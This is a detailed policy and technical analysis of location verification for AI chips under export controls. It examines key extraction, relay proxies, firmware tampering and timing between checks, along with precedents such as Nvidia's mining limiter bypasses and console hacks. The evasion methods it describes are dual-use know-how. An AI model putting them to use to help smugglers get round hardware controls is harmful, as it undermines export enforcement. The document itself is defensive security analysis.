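An attack may still be practical even if it has to be repeated on every chip. If a GPU attack took 45 minutes per chip, as WireTap did on Intel processors, 10,000 chips would take 7,500 hours, or about a year for four technicians. The labor would cost little compared with a shipment worth $300 million, though the 45-minute figure may not carry over to GPUs.

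A class break would remove most of the labour of extracting device keys. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes a possible example, in which an attacker could use software alone to extract the root seed from which an AMD Milan server processor derives its keys. Each processor has a different seed, but the same program can extract it from each machine without soldering or risk to the hardware.

AMD has since patched the flaw that let attackers in. The patch prevents new thefts from updated machines, but it cannot make secrets already copied safe again, because the seed is permanent. The same would be true of a stolen Nvidia identity key. A flaw in the start-up code that Nvidia builds permanently into the chip would be worse, since no update could remove it.

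Researchers outside Nvidia have difficulty searching for such flaws. Gu and colleagues scanned about 4.2 million locations in the H100's control registers, which a server uses to configure the GPU. With confidential computing switched on, 1,042 locations still returned values other than zero or an error. Most of the registers have no public documentation, so the researchers could not tell whether any of the exposed ones were dangerous, and they asked Nvidia what those registers do.

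### Fingerprints instead of keys

The hardware fingerprint that Tee and Happel propose would leave no key to extract. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run the fingerprinting program on it with many random numbers, called seeds, and store the results. A landmark would later send the chip one of those seeds and compare its answer with the stored result.

Tee and Happel adapted a 2025 method for telling GPUs apart through a web browser. They made the signal clearer by warming up the chip first, repeating the race over many rounds and letting only one thread in each GPU processing unit take part at a time. In *DRAWNAPART*, Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2026) extended their related browser technique to detect devices disguised as others.

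The researchers measured accuracy on 24 rented H200s in 480 runs, ten for each combination of chip and seed. They used eight of each ten runs as the stored record and two as later checks, and matched each check with the most similar record. Accuracy was 98.8% for one check (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%) and 100% for the better of two (98.5% to 100%). In a separate test of eight GPUs with 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

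The experiment tested which of 24 GPUs a fingerprint most resembled. A verifier would instead know which chip should be replying and would have to decide whether the fingerprint was close enough to that chip's. Fingerprints from the same GPU occasionally varied a lot, so a strict cut-off would reject some legitimate chips, while a looser one might let a smuggler with thousands of GPUs find one similar enough to pass. Tee and Happel say the method needs tests on many more chips, at different temperatures, and after transport and restarts.

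Registration would also take time, because each check takes about 23 seconds to prepare, with eight runs per seed at 2.9 seconds a run. A chip due for one check a day over five years would need nearly 12 hours of fingerprinting before sale, and one checked hourly would need almost 12 days. The stored seeds and answers would have to remain secret, because anyone who stole them could put the answers on a proxy. A manufacturer whose chips sign with keys does not need such a secret list, because the public keys are harmless if stolen.

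Without the list, an attacker would have to predict how a particular GPU would respond to a new seed. Tee and Happel do not claim to have ruled this out, and they expect that doing so would take repeated attempts by hostile testers. They suggest keeping several fingerprinting programs in reserve so that defeating one would not be enough.

A relay is easier than imitation because the hidden GPU can produce its own genuine fingerprint. Relaying between Osaka and Shanghai along a straight fibre adds 14 milliseconds, less than 0.5% of the program's running time.

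Combining the two methods, with a signature to prove distance and a fingerprint to prove identity, would not stop a smuggler who has copied the key. The proxy in Osaka would sign the timed challenge with the copy, and the GPU in Shanghai would supply the fingerprint by relay, so the verifier would receive a quick reply and the correct fingerprint. The combination would at least force the hidden GPU to stay online and interrupt its work for each check.

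### Spotting a copied key

A verifier may be able to notice that two devices are using the same key. If landmarks in Osaka and Frankfurt received quick replies signed with the same key a minute apart, the two delay bounds would not overlap. No chip could travel the more than 9,000 km between the cities in a minute, so at least one reply must have come from a copy. A copy in Gdansk and an original in Kaliningrad would be harder to catch, since the bounds around two places 100 km apart would usually overlap.

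A careful smuggler would avoid creating duplicates by having the proxy answer every challenge and keeping the hidden chip from contacting any landmark. The verifier would then see only one device, always in the right place. If the hidden chip needs regular permission to keep running, the proxy could collect that permission and forward it.

Duplicates are more likely to appear by mistake, for example if the hidden chip's software contacts Nvidia directly or a later owner tries to register the chip. They are also likely if a thief copies the key of a chip that an honest owner is still using. A counter in each signature would help in these cases because two devices with the same key would eventually report conflicting counts. The counter would not expose the copy if the original chip sent no signatures.

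Once the verifier knows that someone has copied a key, it can revoke that chip's certificate, and the proxy's signatures will then fail verification. If the hidden chip needs regular permission to keep running, it will stop when its last permission expires. Otherwise it will keep computing, and the verifier will have learned only that a chip is missing.

Revocation is less useful against a class break. Nvidia could revoke the certificate for the whole model, but honest owners' chips would then fail verification along with the smuggled ones. If the attack exposed only attestation keys, the company could instead require new firmware, which would give each chip a new attestation key and make the stolen keys useless. If it exposed identity keys, the verifier could not tell genuine chips from copies by their signatures, and would have to rely on inspections or other evidence until replacement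 chips arrived.

Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only processors on a list of those known to be in physically secure places. They also report that some operators of trusted execution environments responded to TEE.fail by trying to verify where their machines are. Both measures make sense for a company protecting its data in the cloud. These measures are little help in checking AI chips for export control, because the verifier would need to know where a chip is before it could trust the key that is supposed to prove the chip's location.

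## Tampering with firmware, drivers and monitoring software

An owner who cannot copy a chip's device key can still change the software around the chip. How much that helps depends on where the location check runs. It could run in an agent (a monitoring program on the owner's server), in the driver that the server's operating system uses to control the GPU, or in manufacturer-signed firmware on the chip.

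| Where the check runs | What the owner can do | What still limits the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Remove it, rewrite it or feed it false data | Signatures made inside the GPU |
| Driver | Rewrite it, and block, delay or alter unsigned messages | Signatures made inside the GPU |
| Signed firmware | Choose which signed version to run, cut the power, control the network | The chip rejects code without a valid signature, unless the owner finds a flaw |

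### An agent on the owner's server

Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, is an agent that exports data from the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the data first passes through the driver and two other Nvidia programs, and all of this software runs on the owner's machine. The owner installs the agent with administrator rights and can remove it the same way, according to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*. Rajaraman and colleagues reject software telemetry because the owner has this control over it.

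A verifier that expects a report from every registered chip would notice a missing agent. False data is harder to spot. For instance, Fleet Intelligence can group machines that customers enrolled at the same site, but customers supply the site labels and could give false ones.

GitLab's *GHSA-prxj-3gcv-cqrh* (2026) describes a flaw in Tesla's telemetry software. The server did not tie credentials to a particular vehicle, so anyone who took them from one hacked car could send reports as any other car. A chip verifier with the same flaw would accept a borrowed attestation like the one in the TEE.fail attack.

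Nvidia says the agent's evidence includes firmware measurements signed by the GPU, which the agent sends to Nvidia's attestation service for checking. The owner can withhold these measurements but cannot change them without invalidating the signature.

That protection covers only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. On the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, the agent runs without attestation, so everything it reports about them is unsigned. Even on newer chips, the measurements do not verify the agent or the operating system.

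### The driver

The driver is a poor place for the location check because an administrator can load a modified one. For Blackwell servers that use Nvidia's NVSwitch chips, the installation instructions call for the open version of the driver, and anyone can edit the source code of its kernel part and rebuild it.

Signed evidence can pass safely through an untrusted driver. The client for Intel's attestation service, for example, collects the GPU's evidence from the driver and sends it on for Nvidia to verify. A compromised driver could block or delay the evidence, but neither would help a chip pass a timing check.

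The risk is greater if the driver measures the delay or controls whether the chip may run, because the owner could change the measurement or delete the check. Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining relied partly on the driver.

### How signed firmware protects itself

Firmware on the chip is the strongest of the three places, because the chip can refuse code that its owner has changed. Designs differ, but a full set of protections works roughly like this:

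1. When the power comes on, the chip runs a small program that the manufacturer built permanently into the silicon.
2. That program checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of firmware and stops if the signature is wrong. Each piece checks the one after it. This is secure boot.
3. The chip compares the firmware's version number with a minimum recorded in its fuses. An update can raise the minimum by burning another fuse, and nobody can lower it again. This is rollback protection.
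4. Before running each piece, the chip calculates a hash, a short number that changes if any of the code changes, and stores it where later code cannot overwrite it. This is measured firmware.
5. When a verifier sends a fresh random number, the chip signs it together with the stored hashes. The verifier compares the hashes with those of approved firmware. This is firmware attestation.

Secure boot prevents altered code from running. Measurement only records what ran, so a chip with measurement alone would run an owner's modified firmware but could not produce a signed report that the firmware was genuine.

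Scott Best of Rambus, quoted by Semiconductor Engineering, suggests that a security processor with its own networking software measure its distance from authenticated servers as part of the chip's start-up sequence. Moving a server normally means switching it off, so a check at start-up would catch most moves. But the chip itself would do the timing, and its owner, who controls the power and possibly the clock signal, might be able to distort the measurement.

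### Four ways the protection can fail

A signature shows that Nvidia released a piece of code, but the code may still contain mistakes. An attacker who exploits one after start-up can change what the chip does, and attestation will still pass because the stored hashes match the approved firmware. The damage depends on which processor has the flaw. Only SEC2, the GPU's small security processor, can read the identity key, so a flaw there could expose the key on every chip of that model. A flaw in firmware that can only request signatures would not let the owner copy the key to a proxy.

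An owner can also exploit old firmware, because its signature stays valid after the manufacturer finds a flaw in it. Rollback protection stops the owner from returning to an old version once the chip has raised the minimum version it accepts, but it does not force anyone to install the update, so a chip that left the factory with flawed firmware can keep it indefinitely. Manufacturers also have a reason to raise the minimum sparingly, since honest owners sometimes need to undo an update that causes trouble.

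The verifier can close this gap by refusing attestations from old versions, but this would also shut out honest owners who update slowly. In a post on Nvidia's developer forum titled *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, the operator of GPU servers on a financial customer's closed network asks whether it has to patch at all.

Debug modes deliberately bypass a chip's protections so that engineers can inspect and control it during development. Manufacturers normally lock these modes before sale. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) describes a misconfiguration in GPU firmware that could let an attacker set an unsafe level of debug access. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-23301* lists the affected Hopper and Blackwell versions. NIST records a related flaw in the same category, and Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260507109* (2026) reports that debug modes could override locks in a microcontroller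 on B300 systems.

The published evidence suggests that these weaknesses threaten location checks less than they seem to. INCIBE rates the GPU firmware flaw 4.2 out of 10 and lists denial of service, meaning a crash or loss of use, as its only consequence. Cybersecurity Help rates the B300 flaw low. Neither mentions access to device keys. If the signed measurements include the debug setting, a verifier can also fail any chip with debugging switched on.

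Attestation covers the firmware at only one moment, and Fleet Intelligence runs its integrity check daily or on demand. An owner who had found a way to run altered firmware could therefore use it between checks and switch back to the approved version for each one. If switching took 20 minutes of computing time a day, the owner would lose 1.4% of the chip's output. Checks at unpredictable times would make this much harder, since the owner would have to switch before the reply was due. Including the firmware measurements in the signed reply to the timed challenge would leave no time to switch, although assembling a longer report might slow the reply and loosen the delay bound.

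### Flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026

The UAE Cyber Security Council has issued several advisories on Nvidia products. GCVE (2025) and Mondoo's *CVE-2025-23337* describe a flaw in Blackwell systems' management controller, a small separate computer that manages the board carrying the GPUs. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) covers a later firmware flaw.

| Component | Disclosed | Severity | Access needed | Source |
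|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management controller, Hopper boards | March 2025 | 8.1 | Administrator of the server's main management controller | UAE Cyber Security Council |
| GPU firmware, Hopper boards | March 2025 | 6.8 | A tenant's ordinary use of the GPU | UAE Cyber Security Council |
| Management controller, GB200, GB300 and B300 | September 2025 | 6.7 | Local administrator | Mondoo |
| Protected chip areas, DGX Spark | November 2025 | Critical | Privileged user | UAE Cyber Security Council |
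| GPU driver for Linux | May 2026 | 8.8 | Local user | UAE Cyber Security Council |
| System firmware, DGX Spark | August 2026 | 8.2 | Privileged user | INCIBE |

These scores are a poor guide to how much a flaw threatens location verification. They measure the danger intruders pose to an owner, so a flaw scores lower if the attacker must already be an administrator, which a smuggler is. The Linux driver flaw has the highest score in the table, but it mainly helps a user gain privileges that the owner already has. The Blackwell controller flaw scores only 6.7, partly because it requires high privileges, yet it could give an owner access to parts of the system that owners are not meant to reach.

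The DGX Spark flaw from November 2025 is the most troubling type of flaw here because it let privileged users reach protected areas of the chip. However, the Spark is a small desktop computer, and the advisory does not list data-centre GPUs as affected. None of these descriptions mentions anyone running unsigned code on a data-centre GPU's security processor or extracting its identity key.

Flaws in server-management software can be even more severe. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports 14 flaws in a program that automates server management. The worst, a password or similar credential written into the code, had a severity score of 9.8. Such flaws matter more to outsiders who want to break into an honest data centre than to smugglers who run their own.

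Nvidia can release fixes before the public notice. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA issues Security Bulletin for GeForce users*, the driver that fixed the May 2026 flaws dates from 28 April. Computer makers can take longer. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) dates an earlier set of driver flaws to 28 January, and Dell released its fix for one gaming laptop 43 days later, on 12 March, according to its *DSA-2026-015*.

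Releasing a patch does not stop a hostile owner, however, because nobody can make the owner install it. An attacker can use the flaw from the day they learn of it until the verifier stops accepting the old version. The length of that period may depend more on the verifier's policy than on Nvidia's engineers.

### Audits and AI-assisted searches

Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that outsiders can audit it. An audit could reassure customers that the agent collects only what Nvidia says it collects, but it could not show a verifier that a particular owner is running the published version.

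An audit of the security processor would be more valuable, because the whole scheme depends on it, but its firmware is secret. Outsiders have made some progress with Nvidia's other firmware. Nvidia credits Alex Matrosov with reporting four flaws, including the DGX Spark firmware flaw of August 2026. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call for heavily vetted, open-source designs for secure boot and tamper-proofing, and for a way to check a scan of a finished chip against its design. They expect checks built into chips to remain open to circumvention until that research advances, and warn that insecure chips may need replacing.

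AI models that search code for flaws could help both auditors and smugglers. Nvidia's driver bulletins listed far more flaws as 2026 went on. The January bulletin listed five, and Tom's Guide's *Update your Nvidia GPU drivers now to protect your PC* counted 15 in May. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reported 114 in the 30 September bulletin, 98 of them in the GPU driver and its firmware. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) gives a severity score of 9.9 for the worst flaw, which is in software that divides a GPU among virtual machines.

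Cheaper AI-assisted searching would produce a rise like this, but so would a larger security team or a different way of counting, and Security NEXT does not report how the flaws were found. The bulletins also count only flaws that defenders have found and fixed, so they do not show how many attackers have found and kept secret.

Suppose AI cuts the cost of finding a usable firmware flaw from $1 million to $100,000. The smuggler's saving per chip depends on the size of the shipment, because a class break spreads the search cost over every chip in it.

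| Chips in the operation | Search cost per chip before | Search cost per chip after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| 10,000 | $100 | $10 |

If chips are worth $30,000 each, a cheaper search matters most to the smallest operation, for which the cost falls from a third of a chip's value to a thirtieth. The saving hardly matters to the largest operation, which could have afforded the search anyway. Cheaper searches would therefore mostly add attackers from the lower tiers.

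Nvidia has an advantage over smugglers in finding flaws, because it can search its own source code and hardware documents while a smuggler has to work from the finished product. Each patch Nvidia releases removes some of that advantage, because comparing the old and new versions can reveal where the flaw was. If AI speeds up that comparison, a verifier will have to refuse old firmware sooner, and more honest owners will miss the deadline to update.

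### A correct verdict on a chip that keeps running

Tampering can disable a chip's lock without affecting the landmark's measurement. Suppose a chip in Shanghai has firmware that should stop it from computing unless it regularly receives permission from the verifier. The owner alters the code that enforces this but cannot access the device key. The landmark in Osaka sends a challenge, the chip signs it, and the reply takes 48 milliseconds. The verifier correctly fails the chip and withholds permission, but the chip keeps computing.

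| What the owner has altered | Result of the timing check | Effect on a lock |
|---|---|---|
| The agent or driver, to block replies | No result | Still stops the chip when its permission runs out |
| Firmware that enforces the lock | Correct | No longer works |
| Firmware that can read the device key | Worthless once a proxy has a copy | The proxy can collect permission for the chip |

Rajaraman and colleagues put their lock in hardware inside the GPU's package and add a watchdog, a timer that ends the chip's permission to run if challenges stop arriving. Cutting the connection would then stop the chip, and changes to the server's software would not restart it. They assume that the owner cannot tamper with the package.

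Nvidia's current chips have no such lock. The company said in December 2025 that its GPUs contain no kill switches or hardware tracking. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, also quoted by Semiconductor Engineering, prefers verification without a lock for now. He argues that verification adds little for an attacker to target, while the wrong people could gain control of a remote shutdown function.

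Without a lock, a failed check has consequences only if someone acts on it, for example by sending an inspector or refusing the buyer's next order. That threat may deter a cloud company that needs more chips next year, but not a short-lived shell company or the new owner in Shanghai.

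## How Nvidia's cryptomining limiter was defeated

In 2021, Nvidia began limiting how fast its new gaming cards could mine Ethereum, then the main cryptocurrency mined on GPUs. The limiter, which Nvidia later named Lite Hash Rate, is the closest field test of a usage restriction on GPUs. The people trying to defeat it owned the cards, ran them on their own computers and could earn more by recovering any of the lost speed.

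### What the limiter did

Miners earned coins by using GPUs to guess solutions to a mathematical puzzle. The hash rate is the number of guesses per second, usually given in millions (MH/s). Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, reported that miners had recently been earning about $15 a day from each RTX 3090, Nvidia's top gaming card, and that professional miners bought cards by the pallet. TechPowerUp reported an estimate that miners and scalpers bought about 700,000 new graphics cards in the first three months of 2021, a quarter of the supply.

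In February 2021, Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the driver for the new $329 RTX 3060 would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. The company also launched a separate line of cards for miners. Smith's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070* (2021) explains that Ethereum mining is easy to distinguish from games because it depends on memory speed and reads memory almost entirely at random. The driver took a moment to detect mining. TechPowerUp (2021) reported a test in which an RTX 3060 began mining at 40 MH/s and then slowed until it reached the limit.

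To stop owners from deleting the limiter, Nvidia had the driver, the chip and the card's firmware check one another. Nvidia first said that nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*. It then narrowed this claim to say that end users could not remove the limiter from the driver. The limiter first failed because Nvidia itself removed it, so that failure did not contradict the narrower claim.

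### From launch to removal

In early March 2021, several publications repeated a claim that Chinese miners had cracked the limiter. The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* reported that none of the miners and mining-pool operators interviewed had seen a working bypass.

A real bypass of the limiter appeared less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale. Nvidia had released a test driver, version 470.05, that included internal development code and left out much of the limiter. Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* describes a test in which changing the driver nearly doubled a card's hash rate. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people could still download it days later, according to Notebookcheck. The damage was somewhat limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and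 because some of the other checks for mining still worked (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*).

In May 2021, Nvidia put a revised limiter on new RTX 3060s and extended it to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) dates the first partial bypass by mining software to 15 August. In October, a program called T-Rex got around the limit by mining two cryptocurrencies at once. Even so, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said miners would not be able to unlock the cards completely, according to ForkLog's *Nvidia rules out full unlock of LHR GPUs for Ethereum mining* (2021), published that December.

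In late February 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ said it had stolen data from Nvidia and demanded that the company remove the limiter, but Nvidia kept it. On 1 March, the group added a demand that Nvidia make all its drivers open source, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022).

NiceHash, a mining-software company, announced a full unlock of the limiter in May 2022. Tom's Hardware confirmed that it worked on an RTX 3080 Ti in *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, and TechPowerUp reported that the Polish site Benchmark.pl had also confirmed it. The unlock did not work on two models with a newer version of the limiter, but TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reports that NiceHash had recovered most of their mining speed by 19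 May.

NiceHash did not reveal its method, so it is unclear whether the software avoided detection or disabled part of the limiter. TweakTown's *NVIDIA LHR crypto mining gimp has been unlocked, for Linux at least* found it suspicious that NBMiner's makers released their own full unlock at almost the same time. None of these reports shows that either team used the data Lapsus$ stole.

Ethereum switched to a system without mining on 15 September 2022. Nvidia removed the limiter from its drivers the following month. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) measured the effect by mining Ethereum Classic, a related currency that the limiter had also slowed.

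| Date | Event | Card | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Nvidia's mistaken driver | RTX 3060 | 22 MH/s | 42 MH/s |
| August 2021 | NBMiner's partial bypass | Limited cards | 50% of full speed | 68–70% |
| May 2022 | NiceHash's unlock, tested by Tom's Hardware | RTX 3080 Ti | 77 MH/s | 108–110 MH/s |
| May 2022 | NiceHash's unlock, tested by Benchmark.pl | RTX 3080 Ti | 85–88 MH/s | 117 MH/s |
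| May 2022 | NiceHash's unlock of the newer limiter | RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB | 50% of full speed | 90% |
| October 2022 | Nvidia's driver without the limiter | RTX 3080 Ti | 75 MH/s | 103 MH/s |

The figures in the two percentage rows come from the software makers, and the rest are outside measurements. The starting rates for the RTX 3080 Ti probably already reflect a partial bypass. In May 2021, before any partial bypass existed, TechPowerUp reported 58 MH/s for that card, about half the 117 MH/s that Benchmark.pl later measured.

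### Why it failed

The limiter slowed a card only when it detected Ethereum mining. Miners could therefore look for ways to mine Ethereum undetected, or use the card's spare capacity to mine a currency the limiter did not restrict. Nvidia could have made detection more sensitive, but that would have risked slowing games and scientific software for the customers it was trying to help.

Miners could also experiment on their own cards for as long as they liked, and those who succeeded had little to fear. NiceHash openly advertised its unlock as a way to earn more. Nvidia could respond with a better limiter in a new driver, but Tom's Hardware pointed out that owners of unlocked cards could keep the driver they had.

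Most miners needed no technical skill to remove the limiter. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* reports that NiceHash's program unlocked supported cards automatically. This made the unlock a class break, meaning that one method worked on every supported card. The main danger for users was downloading a fake, since one supposed unlocker turned out to be malware.

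The signature check worked as designed when the cards accepted the mistaken driver, because Nvidia had signed it. Smith notes that the driver had no expiry date, so miners could keep using it indefinitely. Nvidia's revised cards refused drivers older than a set version (466.71 on three of the models), but that rule alone would not have excluded the mistaken driver, which had a higher version number. The change also did not affect RTX 3060s that Nvidia had already sold.

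Another Nvidia restriction failed in 2024. The company's drivers disabled direct data exchange between RTX 4090 gaming cards, a feature that makes groups of GPUs more useful for AI. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) describes how Tiny Corp., a start-up, worked out how the drivers did this and published modified versions that removed the block. The modified drivers worked because the hardware already supported direct exchange.

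### What it achieved while it held

The limiter made mining less profitable but did not make it unprofitable. Legit Reviews calculated that an RTX 3060 running at 50 MH/s, which required overclocking, earned $5.70 a day and made about $5.35 after electricity, so a card bought at its list price paid for itself in about 62 days. At the limited rate of 22 MH/s, with the same electricity bill, the profit would have been about $2.16 a day:

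$329 ÷ $2.16 ≈ 152 days

Many miners still found a five-month wait acceptable, especially when they could not find unrestricted cards. Notebookcheck, summarising a PCMag investigation, reports that the GPU shortage pushed miners into buying cards with the limiter, which still made money.

The revised limiter lasted longer than the first. It cut miners' speed by about half for nearly three months, then by about 30% for another nine, although mining a second currency made up for some of the loss. Ethereum mining ended four months after the full unlock, so the limiter had slowed miners for about three-quarters of the time it mattered.

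It is hard to establish whether the limiter put more cards in the hands of gamers. More than 80% of the current-generation gaming cards that Nvidia shipped in the quarter to the end of July 2021 had the limiter, according to Nvidia's *Earnings Call Transcript*. Sales of its dedicated mining cards rose from about $150 million to $266 million in that quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Posts All-Time High Quarterly Revenue*. This suggests that some miners switched to those cards, but sales fell to $105 million in the next quarter. Kress said that Nvidia did not know what share of its gaming cards went to miners.

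Resale prices give little sign that the limiter had a large effect. TechSpot (2021) found that the RTX 3060 Ti became 6% cheaper on eBay in August 2021, apparently because limited models had arrived. But the RTX 3070 also had new limited models, and its price rose more that month than any other current Nvidia card's. TechPowerUp reported that in the weeks after 16 May, when prices were falling generally, the price of the RTX 3090 fell by 32% and those of the RTX 3080 and 3070 by 25%. Nvidia never limited the RTX 3090, so the limiter cannot have made it less attractive to miners. Falling mining profits explain the price drops better, and Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023) found that eBay prices followed those profits very closely.

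### How well the comparison fits location checks

A timing check relies on a signature and the landmark's clock rather than on identifying the chip's workload, so disguising the workload does not help a smuggler. A chip that does not respond to a landmark does not pass, whereas a card ran at full speed if Nvidia's limiter did not detect mining.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes disabling AI chips unless they hold an unused licence from a regulator. The chip would not have to detect whether its owner was doing something forbidden. Petrie says public documents suggest the H100 already has the security features this needs, but that physical attacks could still defeat the design unless the hardware is changed.

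A mistaken release would be just as hard to recall from a chip with a lock. If Nvidia accidentally signed firmware that left out the licence check, chips would accept it, and rollback protection would not block it because the faulty version would be new. A verifier could fail any chip that attested to running that version, but the chip would keep computing. The limiter is therefore a closer precedent for locks on AI chips than for the timing check.

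The law also gives chip owners more reason to be careful. Smugglers can go to prison, and the proposed Chip Security Act would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. NiceHash advertised its unlock for gaming cards, but a company could hardly do the same for smuggled chips. The threat of prosecution is much weaker for a buyer in China whom American prosecutors cannot reach.

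NiceHash announced its unlock to attract customers, and reviewers could test it, so Nvidia knew that the limiter had failed. A successful attack on location verification could be harder to discover, because a smuggling network would have every reason to keep a similar tool secret. The verifier might go on trusting the check for years.

Smugglers can also afford to spend much more than the makers of mining software, who were unlocking cards that earned about $5 a day. One company in C4ADS's investigation is a $4.6 billion chip importer already under US scrutiny. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which defined the three attacker tiers, recommends a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of current AI chips before export controls depend on them.

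## Game consoles, region codes and phone locks as precedents

Game console makers have been defending locks against people who own the hardware for much longer than the 20 months or so that Nvidia's mining limiter was in use. A console runs only software that its maker has signed, mainly to prevent piracy. Its owner can open it, disturb its power supply and try again as often as they like, and a smuggler can do the same with an AI chip.

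*Console Hacking 2010*, which bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010) presented at a hacker conference in December 2010, lists how long hackers took to run their own software on closed devices. For the 11 devices with a recorded time, this took between one day (the iPad) and 12 months (the GameCube and the Xbox 360), with a median of three months. These times are for the first success on each device, which may have helped only a few owners.

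### The PlayStation 3 signing error

The PlayStation 3 was the exception on the list, lasting about four years before it was hacked. Sony released it in 2006 with signed start-up code, a processor core set aside for secrets, and a hypervisor, which is software that supervises the operating system. Sony had also let owners install Linux, so hobbyists had less reason to attack the console. It left this option out of a new model in 2009 and removed it from older consoles in 2010. bushing and colleagues argue that the time should be counted from when Sony closed the console to Linux, which reduces it to 12 months.

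The first widely used break was a device, released in 2010, that plugged into the USB port and let owners run pirated games. Sony fixed the flaw with an update. Hackers then extracted the secret that protected the console's repair mode and used leaked service software to reinstall the old firmware.

The signing error did far more damage. Sony signed PS3 software with private keys, using a method that needs a new random number for every signature, but it used the same number each time. Each signature gives an equation with two unknowns, the private key and the random number. A new number for each signature adds another unknown, so nobody can solve for the key. When two signatures made with the same key also share a number, they give two equations with the same two unknowns, and simple algebra gives the key.

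Days after the talk, another hacker published the console's root key, which anyone could use to make code look as though Sony had signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011). Sony had sold more than 35 million PS3s, according to bushing and colleagues. It could correct its signing software, but the key was already public, and Sony had no way to update the earliest start-up code on consoles it had already sold.

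The nearest equivalent for AI chips is the key Nvidia uses to sign firmware. Anyone who had it could make every chip of a given model accept altered code. A verifier could still notice an unfamiliar hash in the chip's attestation, unless the altered code ran early enough to falsify the hash.

Sony's mistake could also expose a chip's device key. If the chip signed its replies to landmarks with the same type of signature and reused a random number, its owner could calculate the key from two replies without opening the package.

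### The Xbox 360 reset attack

Hackers first ran their own software on Microsoft's Xbox 360 in 2006, a year after its release. A later attack measured how long the console took to check a value. The console then went three years without another major break, according to a University of Arizona presentation, and most hackers thought disturbing the hardware would be too difficult or expensive.

In August 2011, a hacker called GliGli showed that a very short reset signal could make the console accept unsigned code. Hackaday's *run unsigned code on any xbox* (2011) reports that this worked on every model, including the newest, but only about one time in four, so starting the console could take several minutes. Owners also had to open each console and add a small circuit, whereas anyone could copy the PS3 key from a web page.

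In February 2025, a researcher released a break for every Xbox 360 model that needed no added hardware and worked on the latest firmware, according to Free60's *Bad Update Hack*. The researcher had spent a lot of time looking for flaws in the hypervisor years earlier and found nothing significant, then returned to it after seven years as a professional security engineer. icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2* calls the hypervisor one of the most secure pieces of code Microsoft has ever written, with only one known software flaw before this one. The break came 19 years after the console's release, but the long wait may partly reflect how few skilled people were still trying.

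### The Switch's flaw in an Nvidia chip

Nvidia made the main processor of the Nintendo Switch, the Tegra X1. Nintendo launched the console in March 2017, and the researcher Kate Temkin disclosed a flaw in the processor in April 2018, according to Silicon Republic's *Researcher finds ‘unpatchable’ vulnerability in Nintendo Switch consoles* (2018). The flaw was in the boot ROM, the start-up program that Nvidia builds permanently into the chip. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) explains that the flaw let an owner take control during start-up and run unofficial software.

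Nobody could fix the Switch consoles that Nintendo had already sold. *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*, by fail0verflow, the group behind the PS3 talk, described every Switch then in existence as vulnerable forever. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, notes that a fix was possible only in newly made consoles. The Switch's Tegra X1 chip was also in Google's Pixel C tablet and Nvidia's Shield media player, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘Unpatchable’ Nvidia Tegra X-1 flaw affects Nintendo Switch and other devices* (2018).

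A comparable flaw in the permanent code of an Nvidia data-centre GPU would be a class break, affecting every chip of that model already sold. Nvidia has redesigned its security hardware since the Tegra X1, so the Switch is better evidence of the damage such a flaw would do than of how likely one is today.

### The Xbox One's 12 years

Microsoft designed the Xbox One, released in 2013, on the assumption that its owner might be the attacker. *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) explained that the console could not trust any data it read from its storage or even its main memory. Nearly six years after launch, nobody had broken its security to enable piracy or cheating.

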